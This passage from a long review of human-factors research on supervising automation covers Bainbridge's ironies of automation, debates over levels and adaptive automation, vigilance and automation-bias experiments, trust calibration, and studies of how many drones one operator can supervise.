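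The first premise describes a habit, and the evidence for it is mostly testimony from people who know the field. Parasuraman and colleagues, quoted on the engineering blog Kitchen Soap (2013), likewise write that designers automate each subsystem where doing so has an economic benefit and leave the operator to manage the rest. Neither source gives figures for how often this happens. Bainbridge also gives reasons for keeping a person besides handling the tasks that designers did not automate. For instance, the public may not accept a dangerous plant with nobody in charge.

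The designer can change the second premise. Bainbridge herself says that a process should shut down automatically if shutting down is simple and cheap, and then nobody has to take over. The argument applies much more strongly to an airliner, which has to stay in the air until it reaches a runway, than to a drone above an empty field, which can land. Some failures develop within seconds, too fast for any operator. Bainbridge says these need a reliable automatic response, and that if there is none and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

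Bainbridge bases the third premise on laboratory studies of vigilance going back to Norman Mackworth's in 1950. She concludes that it is "impossible" for even a highly motivated person to keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That is a strong claim to carry over from the laboratory to a control room, where people have other things to do and alarms to help them. But alarms don't solve the problem, because someone has to notice when the alarm system has failed. Another traditional remedy was to make operators write down readings at intervals, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

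Automation can also hide a fault from someone who is paying attention. If one of a drone's motors weakens, the flight computer drives it harder to keep the drone level, and the operator sees a normal flight until the motor reaches its limit. Bainbridge argues that the automation should monitor for unusual corrections and fail obviously.

Her further objection to monitoring does not depend on attention. If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, which she calls an impossible task. That goes too far, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The drone operator can see at a glance that a proposed route crosses the storm, even if they cannot say which of a thousand other routes is best. The objection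 is strongest when the operator cannot tell a bad answer from a good one by looking at it.

The fourth premise covers three losses, one of which is manual skill. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced process operators moved a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while beginners overshot and swung around the target. She infers that an expert who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner. However, the studies did not follow experts through years of watching, so they cannot show how much skill is lost or how fast. Later experiments with pilots address that directly.

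Operators also need to know how the process behaves, and they acquire this knowledge by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would lack those skills. Finally, operators need an up-to-date picture of the process. She reports that operators of manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over from automation at once doesn't have time to do this.

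The fifth premise is nearly true by definition where operators step in only after a failure. It is weaker where they also take over in ordinary conditions, as a driver does on leaving a motorway, since those takeovers provide practice. To give operators practice, Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, if that is impossible, a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so for extreme situations she wants training to teach general strategies instead of set responses. She also knew of an automated plant where operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present, so some operators seem to have arranged their own practice.

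### What became of the ironies

In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), Barry Strauch compared Bainbridge's argument with three decades of accidents, several of which he had helped investigate at the US National Transportation Safety Board. In one, a cruise ship's officer thought the automatic steering had gone wrong and took the wheel. His corrections made the ship swing further and further until it heeled over by 24 degrees, and 298 people were hurt.

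The accident is better evidence that operators lack an up-to-date picture of the system than that their skills fade. The officer did not know that his captains had given the system unsuitable settings before leaving the bridge, and the investigators blamed those settings and poor training on the system. The swinging does, however, match what Bainbridge had predicted for an operator out of practice.

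Strauch concludes that the ironies remain unresolved. He adds one that Bainbridge did not foresee: designers supply more functions than operators can learn in their training. Not everyone had adopted her remedy of regular manual practice. One airline had discouraged even occasional manual flying, and in 2013 one of its crews let the plane's speed fall too low and crashed at San Francisco.

But Strauch also reports that accidents became rarer while automation spread. Two or three major air transport accidents a year were not unusual in the United States in 1983, whereas the San Francisco crash was still the country's most recent fatal accident involving a commercial jet when he wrote. He credits better procedures, oversight, training and equipment, including automated warnings of high ground ahead. Bainbridge's argument is therefore a good guide to how automated systems fail, but not to whether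 automation makes them safer overall. Strauch's cases can't settle whether it does, because they are all accidents. They leave out the flights on which a supervisor noticed the fault and dealt with it, and the accidents that automation prevented.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, apply the argument to the field that studies operators. They say human factors specialists have treated variation in how people work as a defect and tried to remove it through training, procedures, design and automation. But designers can't foresee every condition of use, so systems work largely because people depart from the plan to handle what it left out.

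Their example is a patient monitor in operating theatres. Before each heart operation, staff plugged in cables, labelled channels and rearranged windows to get a display they could use. They came to call this the "normal" screen, although it appeared only when they set it up. An observer who treated every departure from the default as an error would have recorded many errors.

This extends Bainbridge's argument more than it answers it. She had already remarked that it is odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. Hollnagel and Dekker do not measure how often variation helps and how often it hurts. It hurt when the officer on the cruise ship departed from the plan. They make a strong case against designs that prevent people from adapting, but they do not say which adaptations a designer should allow.

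### The dispute over levels

Hollnagel and Dekker also reject the idea that a machine can take over a person's task and leave everything else unchanged. Johnson and colleagues make this point central to their case against the ten levels. They point out that the original title limited the scale to "a single elemental decisive step". Choosing one new route is such a step, but supervising ten drones for a day is not, so saying that the whole fleet runs at level 6 means very little.

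They also doubt that the levels form a single ordered scale. At level 3 the computer only narrows the choice, but if it leaves out the safest route and the operator has no other way to learn of it, the computer has made the important decision. "Autonomous" can also mean either able to do the job without help or free to decide what job to do. A drone that can reroute itself perfectly but waits for permission has a great deal of autonomy in the first sense and hardly any in the second, so it has no single place on the scale.

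Johnson and colleagues mainly object that levels of automation describe who does what but leave out what each side needs from the other. The computer needs the operator's preferences and any limits on the route. The operator needs the computer's reasons, its level of confidence, and progress updates. Much of this is optional, like a colleague mentioning that they are running late. A drone can complete its flight without the optional information, but Johnson and colleagues suspect that such help separates great teams from good ones. They do not test this.

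Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects that a single scale implies that more automation must mean less human control. He proposes a separate scale for each and advises designers to aim high on both. For example, route-planning software could recalculate a hundred routes every second while the operator drags the line on the map wherever they like. The computer would do most of the work, but the operator would still have full control of the route.

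Much of this disagreement comes from the word "automation". Shneiderman is right that automation can increase without reducing human control if the word means how much work the computer does. But if it means what the computer may do without permission, more automation does leave the operator with less control. If the operator directs a drone west and the computer directs it east, someone must have decided in advance which instruction the drone follows. The ten levels are a reasonable vocabulary for that decision, but they describe the whole working relationship between operator and computer poorly.

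Sheridan defends the levels of automation in his later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*. He writes that they were meant to counter all-or-nothing thinking about automation and were not intended in the 1978 report as guidance for designing systems. Johnson and colleagues quote him expressing surprise that people took the levels so seriously. This defence works for the original report but not for the four-stage model, which Parasuraman and colleagues offered as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far.

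That claim needs evidence that the levels predict how people behave. In their reply to David Kaber's critique of the models, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with much of what he says about the weakness of that evidence. They write that models based on how individuals process information may not describe operators in complex systems, and that the predictions then fail to match what happens in real plants. Designers can still use the levels to list their options and the four stages to avoid overlooking one, but they have to test the options with operators to find out which works best.

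### Adaptive automation

In adaptive automation, the level of automation changes during the work instead of staying where the designer set it. The drone software might normally require the operator's consent for each new route. When more than three drones need new routes, it might instead give the operator 60 seconds to veto each one, then switch back once the queue has cleared.

The trigger can be an event, such as a storm warning or a growing queue. It can also be a drop in the operator's performance, but then the help comes late. Or it can be a physiological sign, such as heart rate, brain activity or eye movement, which might change before performance does. Physiological signs are ambiguous, though, because heart rate can rise for reasons unrelated to the task.

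Early trials gave some support to the idea. Ephrath and Young, whose work Bainbridge reviews, found that people controlled a single thing better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. This suggests that help is most useful when the load is high. The kind of load also mattered. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal flying conditions, presumably because the autopilot was handling them. The pilots reported more planning when the aircraft had an emergency and the autopilot freed them to think.

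Chu and Rouse used a rule like this in a mixed task. When the operator was flying by hand, the computer took over decisions once one other job was waiting, but when the autopilot was flying, the computer took over only once three were waiting.

Who should make the switch is harder to settle. If operators decide, they keep final authority, but they have to notice that they are overloaded and ask for help when they have the least attention to spare. If the computer decides, it must estimate the operator's workload as the work goes on, and the operator must always know which tasks the computer has taken. Otherwise, Enstrom and Rouse warned, the two will be like a human team in which nobody is sure who is responsible for what.

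People may also want the opposite of what the designer planned. Bainbridge cites a 1972 paper by Sinaiko in which people let the computer do most of the work when loads were light, and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. An adaptive system would have given the computer more tasks under heavy loads, when people were taking them back.

In a loose sense, automation that changes level with events has been in regular use for decades. Strauch describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine in 1985. The autopilot held the course with increasingly large corrections until it reached its limit, sounded an alert and disengaged. The aircraft went into a steep dive before the crew recovered it. At San Francisco, the automatic throttle stopped controlling speed after a pilot reduced the thrust by hand, and the crew did not notice the change. Both changes gave work back to crews who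 were already busy, whereas adaptive automation is supposed to relieve them.

Switching the level of automation in response to an operator's mental state has progressed much less. As of 2026, systems that do this using heart rate or brain activity remain largely experimental. The closest everyday equivalent is in some cars, which monitor the driver with a camera or check for movement of the steering wheel, and slow to a stop if the driver no longer responds. These systems detect an unresponsive driver, which is much easier than detecting an overloaded one.

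## Laboratory experiments on monitoring, trust and decision biases

Bainbridge's claim that nobody can watch a quiet display well for more than half an hour goes back to a problem from the Second World War. British airmen searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by radar missed more and more of the blips as their hours-long flights went on, even though they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and Norman Mackworth investigated the problem in the laboratory. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of a US National Research Council book on tank crews, reviews his work and the decades of research that followed.

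### The clock test

Mackworth's participants, British military personnel, watched a pointer that moved round a clock-like dial in single steps. Now and then it made a double step, which they had to report. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session.

Later experiments with many other tasks found the same fall, which researchers call the vigilance decrement. At least half of it usually happens within 15 minutes, and all of it within 20 to 35 minutes. A fall of 10 per cent matters when the signal is a submarine, but it is much smaller than Bainbridge's word "impossible" suggests.

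An observer who reports fewer signals has not necessarily become worse at seeing them. They may have become more reluctant to report anything doubtful. Signal detection theory separates the two by also counting false alarms. It measures sensitivity as

*d′* = *z*(share of signals reported) − *z*(share of non-signals reported)

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose an observer starts by reporting 80 per cent of signals and 10 per cent of non-signals. An hour later the figures are 60 and 3 per cent. Sensitivity is about 2.1 both times, so the observer can tell signals from non-signals as well as before, but now demands more evidence before reporting one.

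Many experiments found that observers grew more reluctant to report signals over time, perhaps because they gradually learned how rare the signals were. Observers seem to lose sensitivity only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a fast stream of events. An employer may only need to assure a reluctant observer that false alarms are acceptable, but an observer who has lost sensitivity needs a clearer signal or a rest.

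Researchers still disagree about what causes the vigilance decrement. The traditional view is that watching is dull but undemanding, so the mind drifts from lack of stimulation. In 1997 Robertson and colleagues proposed a version of this view in which observers "mindlessly" withdraw their effort. Grier and colleagues (2003) argue instead that watching is hard work, which would mean the decrement comes from exhausted attention.

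Several findings favour exhaustion over boredom as the cause. Detection gets worse when more non-signals go by, even if signals make up the same share of the total, whereas a busier display should help if boredom were the cause. Detection also gets worse when events arrive at irregular moments, because observers can't predict when they can rest. *Signal Regularity and the Mindlessness Model of Vigilance* (Helton, Hollander and colleagues, 2005) challenged the mindlessness account by examining the timing of signals. People detect signals faster and more accurately when they come at regular intervals, and someone who was not paying attention could hardly use that pattern.

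Other results are harder to reconcile. Adams and his associates had people watch 6 to 36 sources at once for several hours. Their performance declined little or not at all, as the boredom account would predict, although they missed many signals throughout. Jerison used three displays and found that performance declined from the first signal. Practice may explain some of the conflict. Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until detection became automatic, and their performance then stayed level for the whole session.

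Mackworth found that shorter watches, breaks, feedback and, in the short term, amphetamines all kept performance up. Each of these could relieve either boredom or fatigue, so the results don't show which one causes performance to decline. For a supervisor with little to do, extra work should help if the cause is boredom but tire them sooner if it is fatigue.

### Complacency, and how often a person ought to look

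Most supervisors have other work besides monitoring. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied people monitoring an automatic system while doing other tasks. Across two experiments, 40 participants flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while the automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed.

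For some participants, the automation caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant automation were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than those whose automation kept changing. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whatever the automation's reliability.

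So the poor detection came from the combination of having other tasks to do and using automation whose reliability stayed constant. The experimenters called it complacency, meaning that people checked the system less than they should have. High reliability cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the systems with constant reliability had low reliability throughout. Changes in reliability may have reminded people to check.

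Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, objected to the word "complacency". A missed failure shows that the supervisor was not looking at that moment, but a supervisor with several jobs cannot watch everything constantly. A researcher must work out how often the supervisor should have looked before calling that person complacent.

The sampling calculation in the section on theory shows that if the best interval between looks is 40 seconds and a fault stays visible for 10, a supervisor who keeps perfectly to that interval will still miss three faults out of four. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the use of the term in accident investigations, quotes Moray and his colleague Inagaki: "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator".

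*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied this test to earlier data on how people monitored a flight simulation. It calculated the best way to divide looks among the tasks and the loss from departing from it. In this task, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation lost more by departing from it than others did, which supports the claim that they were complacent. But they moved closer to the best strategy over time. Complacency should grow as people get used to a reliable system, so part of the early shortfall probably had another cause, such as people still learning to divide their attention.

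Counting how often people look at a display does not measure whether they take it in. In one experiment, the automated display lay directly on top of the manual task, and people still missed the automation's failures.

### Automation bias

A complacent supervisor checks the machine too rarely. A supervisor with automation bias relies on the machine's output instead of searching and judging for themselves, which leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the supervisor does nothing because the machine gave no alert, even though another instrument shows the problem. In an error of commission, the supervisor follows a wrong instruction from the machine.

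Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, measured both in an experiment published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Her report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on the map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had a computer that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the computer could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

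Out of 100 events, the computer failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on six more.

| Average per person | With the computer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events it did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | None given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 (94%) | 71.85 (82%) |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

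The students with the computer did better overall, because its help with ordinary events outweighed the errors it led them into. The overall score weights all events equally. If the events that a computer gets wrong are also the dangerous ones, as Bainbridge would expect, people using it could score better overall and still have more accidents.

The 3 per cent figure makes the students who worked without the computer look better than they were, because pressing any button on the six critical events counted as noticing, even if it was the wrong one. The other events required the right button. But the same rule applied to both groups on those six events, so it does not explain the gap between them.

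Moray's objection applies to the errors of omission. A student whose computer announced 94 per cent of events had good reason to check the gauges less often, and could then miss an event because the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, but nobody calculated how much less often it was reasonable to check. The errors of commission are harder to excuse, because the computer's instruction specified which gauge to look at and when, and one glance would have revealed the mistake.

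Skitka then asked whether people fail to check the gauges, or check them and believe the computer anyway. Seventy students imagined themselves as pilots with a failing engine. The computer indicated that one engine was failing while the gauges indicated the other, and the students knew how reliable each source was. Over 18 variations, they showed no overall preference for the computer and generally went with the more reliable source. This suggests that the students in the simulator had not checked the gauges. However, imagining a flight with both readings spelled out involves little of the haste and divided attention of a simulated flight, so people under pressure might still see a contradiction and dismiss it.

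Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a false message announced an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, though they wrote afterwards that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers also found that pilots who described their decisions after simulated flights tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Supervisors' own reports are therefore a poor measure of whether they check.

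### When a person thinks hard and still agrees

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied a slower kind of decision in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*. Thirty airline pilots, averaging 9,300 hours of commercial flying, used a computer to reroute flights around bad weather. Ten sketched routes on a map, and the computer calculated the fuel and timing. Another ten could also ask it for the shortest route within limits they chose, such as no turbulence. The last ten had both tools and saw a suggested route as soon as each case began.

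On one flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program suggested a poor route. It treated the weather forecast as certain and sent the aircraft between two severe thunderstorms that might merge. Of the ten pilots in each group, one in the sketching group chose that route, compared with three in the group that could ask for routes and four in the group that saw it automatically. Even if the designs made no difference, a gap as wide as one against four would occur by chance about three times in ten.

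Nine of the ten pilots who saw the suggestion automatically also worked out a different kind of route in detail, more than in either of the other groups. Several then noticed turbulence late in the western alternative, rejected it for that reason alone, and went back to the eastern route without asking how uncertain the weather was there. One of them said in the debriefing that he actually preferred the western route. Layton and colleagues conclude that "blindly accepting" the computer's advice does not explain such choices.

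On another flight, the computer's suggestion was good. Four of the ten pilots who could only sketch chose a route that took about eight minutes longer and used 3 per cent more fuel, compared with one of the other twenty. Withholding suggestions until the pilot has made a plan might therefore prevent some bad choices but cause others.

Drawing on experiments on computer support, including their own in health care, Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" suggests a single fault in the user, which leads organisations to respond with training or new procedures even though the errors have several causes. The San Antonio flight supports their argument, because an instruction to check the computer's route would not have helped pilots who had already checked it but had compared the routes badly.

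### Biases that need no computer

Automation bias arises when advice comes from a machine, but supervisors are also prone to biases that affect people with no machine to advise them. Cummings and colleagues describe four that matter in military supervision, and each could also affect the operator of a survey drone.

- Anchoring means adjusting a first estimate too little. The operator expects 20 minutes of battery life at take-off, meets a strong headwind, and revises the estimate to 18 minutes when 12 would be right.
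- Availability means judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. A week after a motor failed, the operator takes every wobble for another failing motor, although gusts cause nearly all of them.
- Representativeness means judging by resemblance and neglecting how common each possibility is. A speck on the screen moves like an intruding drone, so the operator concludes that it is one, although almost every speck over this field is a bird.
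- Confirmation bias means looking for evidence that supports a belief and discounting the rest. The operator suspects a faulty camera, studies the blurred photographs, and never opens the sharp ones.

Cummings and colleagues find the first three biases in the crew's decision to fire on an airliner from the warship USS Vincennes. Laboratory studies can separate the biases better than a reconstruction can, but only if they include the right comparison. The pilots who drifted back to the eastern route may have favoured it because it came from a computer or because they saw it first, and the experiment cannot show which.

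*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which studies automation bias and anchoring in the computer-aided reading of tissue samples, discusses a stricter measure of automation bias. Researchers count the cases in which a person first judges correctly alone and then switches to the system's wrong answer. Because the person has already committed to an answer, the switch cannot come from anchoring on the system's answer. However, this measure misses every error made by people who see the suggestion before forming a view, and many systems present it that way.

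### Trust

Trust might explain why people follow a machine, but it doesn't depend only on how well the machine works. In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated juice-pasteurising plant. They could control its pumps and heater by hand or leave them on automatic, and they rated their trust as the experiment went on. When the researchers introduced faults, trust fell and then recovered only gradually, even as the participants learned to work around them.

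In a second study, published in 1994, Lee and Moray also measured participants' confidence in their own manual control. People tended to use the automatic controller when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and to stay with whichever form of control they were already using. So two supervisors who trust a machine equally may use it differently because one is more confident, rightly or wrongly, in doing the job by hand.

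In a 2004 review, Lee and Katrina See describe trust as well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads people to neglect a useful system. They also ask how precisely trust follows differences in capability. Suppose a drone spends equal time over open ground, where its obstacle warnings are right 95 per cent of the time, and near trees, where they are right 65 per cent of the time. An operator who expects 80 per cent accuracy everywhere is correct on average, but trusts the warnings too little in the open and too much near the trees.

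Skitka's experiment suggests that calibrated beliefs about a computer's reliability are not enough to stop people from following its wrong instructions. Her students estimated that about 82 per cent of the computer's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94, yet they still followed two-thirds of the wrong ones. Students who estimated a higher error rate followed fewer wrong instructions, with a correlation of −0.44. Their doubt may have made them check, or they may have noticed more of the mistakes because they checked.

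False alarms can destroy trust even in a good detector. Suppose one flight in 1,000 has a motor fault, and an alarm sounds on 99 per cent of flights with a fault and 1 per cent of flights without one. In 100,000 flights there will be 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only 9 per cent of alarms are genuine. An operator who responds slowly to them has correctly learned that most are false. Designers could make alarms rarer by requiring stronger evidence before one sounds, but the system would miss more faults.

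After many false alarms, people respond late to an alarm or ignore it, whereas many missed faults lead them to check for faults more often while the system is silent, which leaves less time for their other work. A single rating of trust does not show this difference, since an operator may sensibly doubt an alarm when it sounds and still assume that nothing is wrong when it is silent.

### Checking an AI's recommendations

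In most recent experiments, people review recommendations from an AI system. Many of these systems are not part of a control loop, but the experiments test whether people catch wrong outputs, as they must under management by consent.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks of AI, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort, and people who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer. The finding about effort suggests making it as easy to correct an output as to accept it. A design in which accepting takes one click and correcting takes ten encourages people to accept.

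Studies have found less automation bias when the participants were experts working on familiar tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks and gave them problems they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Another three used experts on tasks from their own work and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no bias also used experts on familiar tasks.

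This fits the idea that people don't check carefully when they have no reason to. But the studies differ in many ways besides expertise, and in the simulated engine fire, professionals made the same error in a familiar setting. Having to respond to an apparent emergency in flight may matter more than how much the pilots knew.

How a study measures automation bias also affects its result. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measured it by how often people agreed with the AI, but people should agree with a recommendation that is right. An explanation that raised agreement with correct advice and left agreement with wrong advice unchanged would count as increasing automation bias. The finding in the title, that explanations of fairness led to fairer decisions, therefore does not by itself show that they made people better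 at catching errors.

People may also defer to any confident adviser, whether human or machine. Skitka's flight experiments could not distinguish this general deference from a bias towards machines, because they did not compare the two kinds of adviser. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) makes that comparison. Members of the US Military Academy and the general public classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails, before and after receiving advice from either an AI or a human analyst. The advice varied in accuracy, and the adviser's supposed amount of testing and training also varied. If people switch to a wrong answer equally often for both advisers, general deference explains their errors better than a bias towards machines.

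Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, people overseeing high-risk AI systems must be able to remain aware of automation bias. Skitka tested the effect of such awareness in a second experiment with 144 students, some working alone and others in pairs. A third of them learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them, a third heard only that they must verify every instruction, and the rest heard that they could verify them. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction.

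Learning about the errors reduced the average number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 out of 6 to 2.59, which is still more than two in five. It didn't reduce errors of omission, presumably because people have no cue to start checking when the computer gives no alert. The order to verify, the on-screen reminder and the presence of a second person made no reliable difference to either kind of error. However, the second person had multiplication problems to do as well as monitoring, so a partner whose only job is to check might still help.

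The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, and this had no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable, whatever they had been told, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Because the experimenters did not manage to change how accountable pilots felt, the result does not show that organisations can reduce errors by building a sense of responsibility.

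The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's first interactions with a system strongly affect how they use it later, and suggests helping them form accurate expectations. One way to do this would be to let new supervisors encounter some of the system's typical mistakes during training.

### From an hour in the laboratory to years on the job

Most of these participants were beginners. Skitka's students had two five-minute practice runs, while Stassen estimated that settled control strategies take at least 100 hours to develop. The students also took part for course credit, and missing a gauge put no one in danger. Professionals have more reason to check and know better what to look for, so the students' error rates may overestimate theirs.

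The frequency of failures in the laboratory has the opposite effect, making people seem better at detecting failures than they would be at work. Skitka's computer made 12 mistakes in about 67 minutes. In laboratory vigilance tasks, according to Grier and colleagues, signals typically make up 2 to 5 per cent of events, and in real work they may be rarer still. People detect rare signals less well than common ones, and those who train on frequent signals still detect more after the signals become rare. A supervisor whose system fails once a year has neither advantage. The percentages from these experiments could therefore be too high or too low for a particular control room, although differences between conditions, such as the effect of competing work, are more likely to apply there.

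Longer sessions would help only up to a point. If a system fails once in 1,000 hours of operation, researchers need about 10,000 hours of monitoring to see ten failures. Divided among 80 participants, that is 125 hours each, whereas Skitka's students spent about an hour at the controls.

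## Simulator experiments on supervising many drones

Drone simulators give one person a whole mission to run, unlike laboratory tasks that isolate one weakness at a time. The participant usually sits at two screens, with a map on one and schedules, messages or camera pictures on the other. The drones fly themselves, and the participant redirects them as the situation changes. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, for example, participants watched live pictures from four simulated drones searching several routes for enemies, then chose the safest route for a convoy.

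Mitchell and colleagues built a simulation in which 12 people each supervised four armed drones through two half-hour missions. Nine of the 12 were US Air Force officers or in officer training, but none had supervised military drones. They had to hit 19 targets on schedule, avoid threats and bring the drones home in time. A score out of 1,000 combined the results. About every two minutes, they received a question by text message, such as how many drones would reach their next waypoint by 12:05. The accuracy of the answer measured situation awareness, and the delay in answering measured how busy the person was. Participants also rated their own workload after each mission.

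The answers to the questions did not match an observer's ratings of awareness, so the researchers discarded the answers and kept the ratings. But the ratings depended partly on missed targets and idle drones, which also affected the mission score, so measured awareness and performance were bound to correlate to some extent.

### Eight, twelve or sixteen missiles

Cummings and Guerlain tested 42 US Navy personnel on a simulation of the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that can receive a new target in flight. Each person supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. Urgent targets appeared every four minutes in one condition and every two minutes in the other. Cummings and colleagues report that performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12 in both conditions. The results also supported the 70 per cent limit on how busy an operator can be.

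The finding on awareness is less certain than the one on performance. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, which Cummings wrote before the main paper came out, reports no significant difference in awareness between workload levels. She suggests that the questions may not have been sensitive enough, or that answering them may have made some people lose track of the missiles.

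Performance had already fallen at 16 drones, and nobody tested 13, 14 or 15, so the experiment puts the limit for this task somewhere between 12 and 16. Other writers have treated 16 as a general limit. *Cognitive Limits on Simultaneous Control of Multiple Unmanned Spacecraft* describes it as established for simple tasks by research on both air traffic control and drones, though it adds that the maximum depends heavily on the task. The air traffic studies that seem to confirm this number compared controllers handling 17 aircraft with controllers handling 10 or 11, which leaves an even wider range for the limit.

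The missiles also needed little from their operators. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) divides the work of running a drone into three nested loops. The innermost keeps the aircraft stable, the next steers it along its route, and the outermost manages the mission and the payload, such as a camera or a weapon. The Navy personnel worked only in the outermost loop. Operators who also have to help with navigation can control far fewer vehicles.

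| Vehicles | What the person does | Number | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reconnaissance drones | Navigates and runs the payload, with automatic help | 2 | Estimate that assumes reliable automation |
| Armed drones that propose plans | Accepts, rejects or replaces each plan | 4 | Design limit chosen after tests with 4, 6 and 8 |
| Armed drones attacking air defences | Redirects and reschedules | 5 | Estimate for that mission's demands |
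| Munitions that share out the work themselves | Sets goals | 8 | Demonstration of abilities not yet in service |
| Cruise missiles | Chooses targets | 12 | Highest number tested before performance fell |

Some of these figures are estimates and one is a design decision, so their spread matters more than their exact ranking. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, a later set of experiments with experienced operators, found that one person could efficiently supervise up to 15 drones when the job was only to monitor their technical health. The researchers then studied mission and payload control separately, because a mission demands more than health monitoring.

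### What overload looks like

Information overload occurs when more information arrives than the supervisor can use in the time available. In the four-drone simulation, Mitchell and colleagues produced it by changing the plan more often, 13 times in the busy mission compared with 7 in the quieter one. For instance, a new target might appear, or a drone might have to return early.

Queues accounted for 5 per cent of waiting time in the quieter mission and 11 per cent in the busy one. Unnoticed waits made up the largest share, rising from 63 per cent in the quieter mission to 72 per cent in the busy one, although that increase was not statistically significant.

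The method probably inflated the share of waits counted as unnoticed. The researchers attributed a wait to lost awareness unless the operator was attending to the waiting drone, or was busy with another one and quickly moved on. This would have included waits where the operator had seen the problem and decided to leave it for a minute. Still, unnoticed waits were by far the best predictor of the mission score, with a correlation of −0.89, compared with −0.26 for time spent working out and entering commands. Some of the link between unnoticed waits and the score is automatic, because a missed target both lowered the score and added 30 seconds of waiting.

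Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added such waits to the fan-out formula, and the predicted number of drones fell by up to 67 per cent, enough to cut a prediction of ten drones to three or four. Even under management by exception, it fell by 36 per cent, which would cut ten to about six.

Overload also narrowed people's attention. Some participants in the four-drone simulation had a coloured timeline that showed when each drone should arm and fire. Many of them watched it almost exclusively and flew drones through threats that were plainly visible on the map. Others tried to fire when the timeline showed that it was time, then found that the drone was circling the wrong target. Participants with a plain table of times had to keep comparing it with the clock on the map screen, which took more effort but meant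 that they looked at both.

Answering messages takes up attention that operators need for supervision. In the missile experiment, Cummings noticed that many people answered every question in the chat window before dealing with an urgent target, although trainers had repeatedly told them to put targets first and chat last. She classed people as "chatty" if they were still answering a message ten seconds after an alert to retarget a missile. Chatty people tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.29.

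This relationship is modest, accounting for less than a tenth of the variation in scores, and the experiment was not designed to test it. People who were struggling with the missiles may also have turned to the chat because the questions were easier. Cummings cites office experiments in which messages disrupted work less when they were relevant to the current task, or when the computer delayed them until a better moment. A military system that delayed messages would need a way to identify which ones could wait.

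Another approach is to detect overload as it happens. *Dynamic Operator Overload* describes a model that predicts when an operator will fail to protect a drone from a hazard, based on the operator's eye movements and the time left to act. Alerts based on these predictions halved the rate of damage. The experiment compared the alerts with no alerts, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from eye tracking and how much from having any warning.

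### A forecast that made things worse

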